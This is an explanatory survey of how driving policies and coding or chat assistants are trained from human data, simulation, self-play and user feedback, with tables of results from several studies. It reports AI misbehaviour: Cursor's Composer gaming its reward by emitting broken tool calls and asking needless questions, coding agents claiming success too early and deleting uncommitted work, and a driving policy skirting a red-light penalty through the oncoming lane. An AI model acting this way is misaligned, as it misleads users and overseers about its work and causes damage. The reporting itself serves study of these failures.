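| Planner | Average distance from human's path | Planned path hits another road user | Planned path hits the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Car's own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
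| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and car's motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and car's motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The network without cameras did about as well as the best systems on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where it is usually enough to carry on as before. Li and colleagues added the measure in the last column, which shows that the network's planned paths hit the road edge almost twice as often as UniAD's.

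The systems with cameras may not have used them much either. Li and colleagues found that replacing all of VAD's images with blank ones hardly worsened its planned paths, while giving it a false speed of 100 metres per second made the paths wildly impractical.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests, arguing that they are fast and that the real problem is the choice of test data and measures. Better measures help, as the road-edge column shows, but they can't test whether a policy recovers from its own errors.

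The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a move towards closed-loop testing in newer benchmarks. In the first version of NAVSIM, the policy plans once from recorded images, and a program simulates the plan for a few seconds. The score covers safety, progress and comfort instead of distance from the human's path. But the traffic doesn't react and the policy gets no new images, so the test is still essentially open-loop. The second version adds a stage with artificial images that depend on what the policy did first. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, and AlpaSim generates photorealistic images as the car moves.

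### Turning recorded drives into recoveries

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy for Waymo on about 60 days of continuous human driving. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights and a box for each road user. Such drawings are easy to alter, so the researchers could add examples of the car off course, as ALVINN's software had done by shifting camera images. They moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and computed a smooth path back to where the human had gone. The altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

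Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added penalties for both errors, which gave the policy examples of collisions that the human drivers had never had. In a random half of the training examples, they also removed the reward for matching the human driver to give the penalties more influence.

In the next test, the simulated car started off-centre before a curve, in 20 variations. The policy that only imitated human driving never recovered. A policy also trained on altered paths recovered in half of the variations, and the full method recovered in all of them. The full method also hit a parked car in 10% of trials, compared with about half for the other versions, and it later drove a real car. Yet in an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the full method made larger errors than the imitation-only policy.

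This approach requires knowing what a good recovery looks like. A smooth curve back to the lane is easy to compute, but the right way to merge into heavy traffic depends on how other drivers respond. Bansal and colleagues expected that such situations would require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### Adding rewards to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy $\pi$ maximizes

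$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the total reward in simulation, where the policy loses points for getting too close to other road users or the road edge. The second is behaviour cloning on the recorded data $D$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but elsewhere the policy depends mainly on the reward.

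The table shows how often the car collided or left the road in ten-second scenes, after training on the hardest tenth of the data.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Rewards helped most in the hardest scenes, where demonstrations are scarce, but they weren't necessary for ordinary driving. Another policy, which practised imitation in the simulator without a safety reward, failed in only 2.45% of all scenes but 4.21% of the hardest ones. When the first policy was trained without imitation, it swerved, braked abruptly and made slow progress.

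The other road users in this simulator repeated their recorded movements. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 happened because the car was no longer where the human driver had been and a replayed road user ran into it, when a real driver might have braked.

### Practising with copies of itself

In self-play, the policy being trained also controls the other road users, so they react to what it does and improve along with it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called Gigaflow in which a policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres without any human driving data. One network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Each road user had its own mixture of rewards for things such as reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so some were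 cautious and others ran red lights. The policy had no advance information about which kind it would encounter.

The trained policy beat the best specialized systems on three closed-loop benchmarks, two of them based on recorded real traffic. On one benchmark, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five of those collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulated drives, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with all kinds of people, whereas every other road user in the long simulated drives was a copy of the policy with settings that put safety first.

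Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caution that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors can supply this information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to images.

Policies that practise only with each other may also develop habits that don't work with people, which *SPACeR* (2025) describes as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. For example, simulated cars that all learn to squeeze through narrow gaps at speed can do so safely together, but a human driver won't expect it.

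### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data it takes to correct such habits. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes.

They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving by expert drivers in Waymo's cars. This policy, the anchor, then stayed fixed while a new policy learned from scratch by self-play. The new policy practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also added a penalty for differing from the anchor:

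$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{a} \tau(a \mid o) \log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the policy observes, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The sum is zero if both policies give every action the same probability. Suppose that at a junction the anchor would give way with probability 0.8 and go with probability 0.2. The sum is 0.19 if the new policy gives way half the time, and 1.36 if it gives way only 10% of the time. The penalty discourages pushing in, but the policy can still depart from the anchor when the reward outweighs the penalty.

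Unlike ordinary behaviour cloning, this penalty applies in situations that the new policy gets into by itself. The anchor may give poor guidance there because it learned only from expert driving. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed 37% of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the new policies on 10,000 other scenes in which the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements. They compared the policies with SMART, a model that learned by imitation from the full dataset. A collision counts as at-fault if the car was moving towards a road user in front of it.

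| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Completed without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, SMART | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the car also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes it completed hardly changed. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the remaining collisions were milder. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% with it.

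The human data mainly changed how the policy drove. Without it, the policy rushed, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average instead of 6.4. Adding the data led the policy to keep larger gaps, give way at junctions and avoid cutting in. Policies trained without human data already reached their destination almost every time, so that ability came from self-play.

The researchers also varied how many recorded scenes the policy practised in. Each scene had its own map. The next table shows at-fault collisions in the 200 test scenes where the car's path crossed other road users' paths most often.

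| Scenes for self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Thirty minutes of human driving helped at every number of scenes tested. Three hours gave worse results than 30 minutes with up to 10,000 scenes, and about the same with 50,000. Cornelisse and colleagues don't explain this and say it is unclear how the anchor's properties affect the result. They list only one random seed for training, so chance may account for some of the difference. Thirty hours with 50,000 scenes gave the lowest rate, 2.1%, so more data isn't always harmful. But a separate measure of how closely the policy's driving resembled human driving stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of data.

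The variety of scenes mattered much more. With no human driving to imitate, going from 10 scenes to 50,000 reduced at-fault collisions from 46.2% to 4.9%. But these scenes also come from recordings, which supply the road layout and everyone's starting position and destination. The 50,000 scenes amount to 125 hours of recorded traffic, so the "30 minutes" counts only the driving that the anchor copied.

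In these difficult scenes, SMART's at-fault collision rate was 2.7%, about the same as the rate for the self-play policy with 30 minutes of human data and 50,000 scenes. Self-play no longer had an advantage in at-fault collisions, though it completed 93% of the scenes compared with SMART's 43%.

Replayed traffic is also an imperfect substitute for people. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic, the rate of at-fault collisions with that traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, but it was 0.8–1.2% when the policies drove among copies of themselves. A policy that does well with recordings can therefore do worse with road users who react. It is still unclear how far these results carry over to real roads.

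Other researchers want to train without human driving data. *TerraZero* (2026) criticizes an earlier method that also combined self-play with imitation for tying the policy to recorded behaviour and limiting what the policy can discover. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together in program-generated scenes, using no recorded driving.

### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system with three parts, all derived from one large model. The driver chooses the car's path, the simulator creates traffic and sensor data, and the critic judges the driving. The driver practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards or penalties for its actions. The simulation is closed-loop, so if the car brakes to avoid someone cutting across three lanes, the surrounding traffic reacts.

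The critic also searches records of real driverless trips for poor driving. For each case it finds, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them, and tests the result in simulation before releasing it to the cars. According to Waymo, the critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week, as well as tens of billions in simulation. This frees engineers to work on the hardest cases.

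Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving for its training data, but its cars have now driven much further by themselves than people have driven them. Waymo doesn't publish results that separate the effect of simulation from that of real driving. Because the driver, simulator and critic come from the same underlying model, they could all miss the same hazards. If that model doesn't recognise a hazard, the simulator may never create it and the critic may never penalize the driver for mishandling it, though a real trip can still reveal it.

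### What nobody thought to model

Simulators contain only what their developers put in, deliberately or through data. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) encountered this limitation when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored about 30 out of 100 on one CARLA benchmark, while Gigaflow scored 93.

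Some failures came from how the simulator represented and rewarded traffic rules, not from size. The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the policy for crossing it. The policy sometimes drove round the line through the oncoming lane. The simulator also gave no reward for obeying stop or yield lines. When two cars approached a junction, the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the policy changed which car gave way in only one of 63 test scenes.

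The simulator's physics also caused problems. Early policies took bends at impossible speeds until the simulator limited tyre grip. They also made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls, until training included random variation in steering and acceleration. The simulator also assumes perfect perception, whereas a real car must handle hidden objects and detection errors. Sisask and colleagues fixed the grip and control problems, but the others remain. They suggest an extra penalty to close the red-light loophole. Giving way is harder to reward because they have not yet found a general method for determining whether a car gave way at a line. Real roads may also present problems that no test has revealed.

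A simulator built from real driving logs can include things that an engineer would not have thought of. Waymo, for example, can turn a recorded scene into a simulation and change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other road users.

Developers can also use driving logs to train a simulator to predict how the world responds to a car's actions. Behaviour cloning learns $p(a \mid s)$, the probability that a human takes action $a$ in situation $s$, while a simulator needs $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that situation $s'$ follows that action. Supervised data may therefore be useful for training the simulator even when it shows bad driving. If a lane-keeping car drifts towards a lorry before its driver takes over, the policy shouldn't copy the drift, but the log shows how the car moved and whether the lorry made room.

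A simulator trained on driving logs can also get causes wrong. Suppose a driver often brakes after seeing brake lights three vehicles ahead, and the vehicle directly in front slows a second later. If the log doesn't record the distant lights, the simulator could learn that braking makes the vehicle in front slow down. A policy that practised there would learn to expect an effect that braking doesn't have on real roads. The model in the box game makes the same mistake when it treats its own choice as a sign of what the expert knew. Developers could check for this by having a test car brake at random moments on a closed course.

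A simulator built from logs of supervised trips will also lack problems that people solve without anyone recording them, such as a door a passenger left open.

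## What do models learn from people using AI assistants?

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, says that the user is the hardest part of a coding assistant's work to simulate. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and trains its model partly on the responses of real users. How well this training works depends on how much a user's response reveals about the quality of the assistant's work.

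### What users keep and what they reject

Baumann and colleagues collected coding sessions containing more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. They traced each line the assistants wrote and found that 59.4% of the assistants' code survived into what users committed. Users deleted about 30%, and the assistants rewrote about 8% themselves, typically after a complaint.

In the first release of the data, in April 2026, 44.3% survived. The rate may have risen since then because the assistants improved, because users check less, or because the later release covers more than three times as many projects. Sessions in which the assistant wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues warn that a higher survival rate in these sessions may reflect less scrutiny.

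Their security results are a reason to take that warning seriously. They ran an automatic checker on the project before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by the assistant introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the assistant shared the writing and 0.12 when the user wrote everything. The projects may differ in other ways, but a training program that rewarded all surviving code would also reward vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed.

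Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what users object to. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 sessions from that April release, and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the assistant or complained. In 38% of the 16,118 episodes, the assistant had broken an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Faulty code played a part in only 18%. (An episode could belong to several categories.)

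In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, such as when an assistant rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. But these figures cover only mistakes that a person caught. Among problems whose outcome was recorded in the log, assistants fixed 91.5% only after the developer objected and 3.0% without prompting. The method exaggerates this contrast because it identifies problems from developers' objections, and so misses many that assistants fixed unprompted. It also misses faults that developers repaired without comment.

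When a malformed command was visibly resolved, the assistant had corrected itself about a fifth of the time, more often than with other mistakes, because an error message usually exposes the fault at once. With other mistakes, the developer was often the only one to point out the fault. Tang and colleagues doubt that relying on constant developer review for safety can scale to long background tasks.

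### Work that users see only at the end

GitHub's Copilot can also work on a task alone and submit the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a developer can merge into the project. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 such pull requests from the second half of 2025. In 58%, nobody gave Copilot any feedback after the initial assignment. Developers merged 62% of that group, and added no commits of their own to 62% of those they merged. Multiplying these shares shows that developers merged about 22% of all the pull requests without giving feedback or adding commits.

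This is closer to autonomous action than an ordinary coding session, because nobody checks each step. But a person still decides whether to merge, and merging doesn't prove that the code works. The tasks may also be easy. Sohail and colleagues examined two of the pull requests that developers had merged unchanged, and both corrected typing errors.

Developers merged 78% of the pull requests on which they gave feedback. The feedback probably helped in some cases, but developers may also comment mainly on work they think is worth saving. In one project, a developer asked Copilot to use the name "File" instead of "FileObject", then closed the pull request and assigned the same task again. Copilot repeated the mistake, and did so again on a third attempt after the developer put the correct name in the task's title. A correction improves the current attempt, but it doesn't change the model unless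 somebody trains on it.

### How approval changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on the use of its coding assistant, Claude Code. New users let the assistant run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, at 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users.

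Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and so rarely need to stop the assistant, while experienced users let it run and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, when a log shows an uninterrupted step, a new user has at least clicked to allow it, but an experienced user may never have looked at it. Users approve nearly all the permission prompts Claude Code shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so an approval carries little information.

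Users also do much more than approve an assistant's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A language model rated each user's knowledge of the task and judged whether the session had succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate knowledge in 28–33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%.

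Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference in success rates. Success therefore depends partly on the user. The study excludes sessions with no user in the conversation, so it doesn't measure how often the assistant succeeds alone.

### Learning which suggestions people accept

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, so its developers have a lot of data on what users accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to turn this data into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns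 on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps a programmer, who can write the difficult parts without distraction, but an assistant working alone has to write those parts itself.

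*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code programmers eventually wrote. When the editor requests a completion, a program records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between these two blocks until the programmer moves to another file or changes the blocks. The program uses the last version as the correct answer to the original request, whether the programmer accepted, edited or ignored the model's suggestion.

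By then the programmer may have written far more than one suggestion should contain. A larger language model therefore cuts the answer down to the next logical unit, short enough for a user to verify in seconds. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the model should suggest anything. Dong and colleagues also limit how many examples have "suggest nothing" as the right answer, because too many make the model overly reluctant to make suggestions.

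One AI coding assistant was trained on 50,000 examples from developers at Tencent Cloud. Over five months, as the training method was refined, the share of its suggestions that developers there accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the share was 25.01% with the old model and 37.55% with the new one, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent Cloud's developers. The AI's share of all code written rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% at Tencent Cloud and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside it.

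Acceptance measures how well the model helps a user who chooses where to work and checks each suggestion. Every request also starts from code the user has already put in order, so errors have little chance to compound. Dong and colleagues nevertheless treat acceptance as a measure of how well the model reaches the right result by itself.

This arrangement suits answers that a person can verify in seconds. A system working alone needs to complete much longer tasks, and Dong and colleagues leave the study of assistants that carry out many steps for future research. They also caution that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround. A model trained on that code would learn the workaround without learning that the programmer intended to replace it.

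### Training Composer on its users' responses

Composer is Cursor's model for larger tasks, which involve reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues then train it further with reinforcement learning on sessions with real customers. They release a version, collect billions of words and word fragments from its sessions, and convert users' responses into rewards. After adjusting the model, they run automated tests to catch anything that got worse, then release the new version.

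A full cycle takes about five hours. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning it comes from the version of the model being trained. Older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps users. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that progress requires large batches.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of the model in live use to measure the effect. Edit persistence, which reflects whether Composer's edits stay in the project, rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%.

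The first two measures depend on users' judgement, so they would also improve if users checked less. The automated tests might show whether Composer works better alone, but Jackson and colleagues describe them only as a safeguard and give no scores. Nobody has reported whether this training makes Composer better at completing a whole task alone.

Most of Composer's interactions are still short, and users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future assistants to work in the background for hours between responses. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. They are still adapting their training to these longer tasks.

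### Two ways to avoid a penalty

While training on users' responses, Composer developed two bad habits. In both cases, it could lose reward for a poor attempt but not for avoiding the attempt.

The first habit was to produce broken tool calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a proper attempt earns on average

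$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

Training therefore makes such attempts less likely. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Discarding an example has roughly the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, which is better than −0.4. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. On a task with an 80% chance of success, a proper attempt would still earn 0.6 on average, so training would not favor broken calls on easy tasks. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

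The second habit, asking clarifying questions, was harder to recognize because such questions are often appropriate. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. When an edit was risky, Composer could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead, which left no new code to judge. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more and more questions, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline while monitoring Composer and changed the reward to stabilize the edit rate.

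When an assistant asks an unnecessary question, a user can tell it to get on with the work. If nobody is there, the assistant has to either wait or continue without an answer, and this training did not reward it for continuing well. But penalizing all questions would also be a mistake, because Claude Code already asks very few, and many of the complaints Tang and colleagues studied began with a request that left something important unspecified.

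Jackson and colleagues argue that such habits are easier to detect with real users than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want the work done and will complain if it isn't, but only about failures they can see.

### Learning from conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied feedback in a public collection of more than a million ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of user messages, the user tried again with added feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

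For each complaint, a language model rewrote its answer using the user's comment. Jin and colleagues then trained the model to make the rewritten answer more probable relative to the original. They also gave it a summary of the user's preferences, based on that person's earlier conversations. To find out how much the comments contributed, they trained another copy on answers that the model had rewritten without the comments.

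The table shows how often a language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers. In the first test, the judge compared them with ChatGPT's original answers, as the user might have done. The second, AlpacaEval 2.0, is a standard test of how well models follow instructions.

| Training | Test based on real users | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Answers rewritten without users' comments | 46.3% | 34.7% |
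| Answers rewritten with users' comments | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement occurred even without users' comments. The comments added 5.7 points on the test based on real users, but only half a point on AlpacaEval 2.0. They therefore mainly taught the model what those users wanted, and had little effect on its general ability to follow instructions.

The feedback was also noisy. When Jin and colleagues trained on the rewritten answers without filtering out poor ones, the gain on the test based on real users shrank to 2.5 points. One possible reason is that they had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the data with answers from the model they were training. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers and may not have applied to the new ones.

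Jin and colleagues also tested the model on reasoning problems, which it had to solve without anyone commenting on its work. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the feedback used in training came from simulated users. They responded to incorrect solutions of mathematics problems with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", based on marks that people had given each step. Real users often don't know which step is wrong. The problems also required only an answer, not a series of actions with consequences, so the result doesn't show whether feedback from conversations helps a model act alone.

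### When users thank the model for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models on users' reactions and tested them on complete tasks that nobody corrected. Each model worked through 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts the model would train on that night. Regular exams used tasks that the model never trained on. Kongsilp repeated this in 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

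Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The next table gives average exam scores out of 100 after two weeks in the first experiment. The models started at about 13.

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Exam score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
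| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Users' verdicts were useful when the training program read them correctly, even with at most seven examples per run. Three of the five runs scored between 54 and 61, while the other two stayed near the starting level. Models that judged themselves did well for a week and then declined. In a longer self-judgement experiment, the decline continued, and the average score after a year was 5.

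The model learned the simple skill of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. WebShop therefore shows that reactions can teach a model to finish a task, but doesn't show that they can improve the quality of its work.

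Real users don't always give a clear verdict, so Kongsilp made the simulated users more polite and trained a separate model to interpret their reactions. In three of five runs, the exam score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of those runs had trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with the user thanking the model. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers for under $60 and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the interpreting model gave that message the highest possible rating.

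An improved version first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the score when the program knew the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, so this version got only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 with true outcomes. By day 60, the four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their examples were failures. Kongsilp could not determine why the scores fell.

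Interpreting a user's reaction correctly doesn't help if the user is mistaken. Kongsilp also used a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Customers sincerely thanked the model after tasks it had not completed, and the model had failed in 80% of the conversations it trained on. After 30 days, the larger of two models completed 4% of exam tasks, down from 23%.

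Training on true outcomes also reduced that model's success rate, to 13%, so bad feedback doesn't explain the whole decline. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, which the model had practised. It completed 2% of them after learning from customers' reactions and 35% after learning from true outcomes.

These were small models with simulated users, and larger models may be less fragile. Kongsilp suggests relying on a user's verdict only where the user can check the result, and combining it with verified outcomes where they exist. Users of coding assistants can easily see whether a "save" button works, and the project's tests may reveal other faults. A security vulnerability is much harder to see, so a user may thank the assistant for code that contains one.

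## How are language-model agents trained to work unsupervised?

Developers train language models to finish long tasks alone by adding practice to human data. The model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by issuing one command after another in a copy of a website or software project, and learns from the results. Developers add this practice because a user's thanks are weak evidence that a program works, and running its tests is usually more reliable.

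### Trying what the expert didn't do

Behaviour cloning shows an agent what the expert did, but not what other actions would have led to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, collect some of this missing information without using any reward. In each situation recorded in the expert demonstrations, the agent proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. A program carries out each alternative from that same situation and records the situation that follows. In a flight-booking task, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message, which a demonstration of a successful booking would never contain.

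Zhang and colleagues use these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict them. The situations are text, so this is the same kind of task as predicting any other text, and training makes

$$-\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

as small as possible. The same network then learns the expert's actions by behaviour cloning, so its knowledge of consequences can influence its choices.

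In self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the result of its own alternative, and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the model would have clicked on a $30 red one. The model writes that the red shirt is over budget. It then learns to produce this explanation, followed by the expert's action, from the situation alone.

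The researchers tested both methods in eight simulated environments. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. (For questions answered by searching, the score measures overlap with the correct answer.)

| Environment | No further training | Behaviour cloning | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
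| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Calling software functions (BFCLv3) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering by searching (SearchQA) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Website tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

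Both methods beat behaviour cloning in every setting tested, and they also did so with two other small models. Self-reflection helped most on tasks such as travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints at once. On website tasks, the agents still failed more than 90% of the time.

The methods also reduced the need for human data. In the online shop, agents trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than a clone trained on all of them. For household tasks, half the demonstrations were enough.

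A further comparison suggests that the observed results mattered more than the extra reasoning. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on them reduced its success in the shop from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues think that such explanations may contain invented facts. Observed results also counter self-delusion, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence about the world, because they show what its actions lead to.

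Each alternative lasts only one step and begins in a situation the expert reached. The agent therefore sees what one mistake leads to, but gets no examples of how to recover from it or of situations reached after ten mistakes. The program also has to return to the same situation for every alternative, which is easy in a copy of a shop but impossible after a real purchase.

### Rewarding finished work

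Reinforcement learning can train an agent on whole attempts at a task if a program can evaluate the finished work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this training for the company's coding model, which Cursor also trains on the responses of live users. In each exercise, the agent gets a task, a copy of a software project on an isolated virtual computer, and the same kinds of tools as in the product, including web search. It has to explore the project and write its own tests because no user is there to point out mistakes.

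The agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt earns a reward $R_i$ for correct, concise and well-engineered code. With $G$ attempts, training compares each one with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Actions become more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A common version of this method also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor leaves out that step because it can make a trivial fault count as much as complete failure. For example, if three attempts earn 1 and a fourth fails and earns 0, the fourth has $A = -0.75$, or $-1.73$ after the division. If all four succeed but the fourth loses 0.02 for untidy code, it has $A = -0.015$, which also becomes $-1.73$ after the division.

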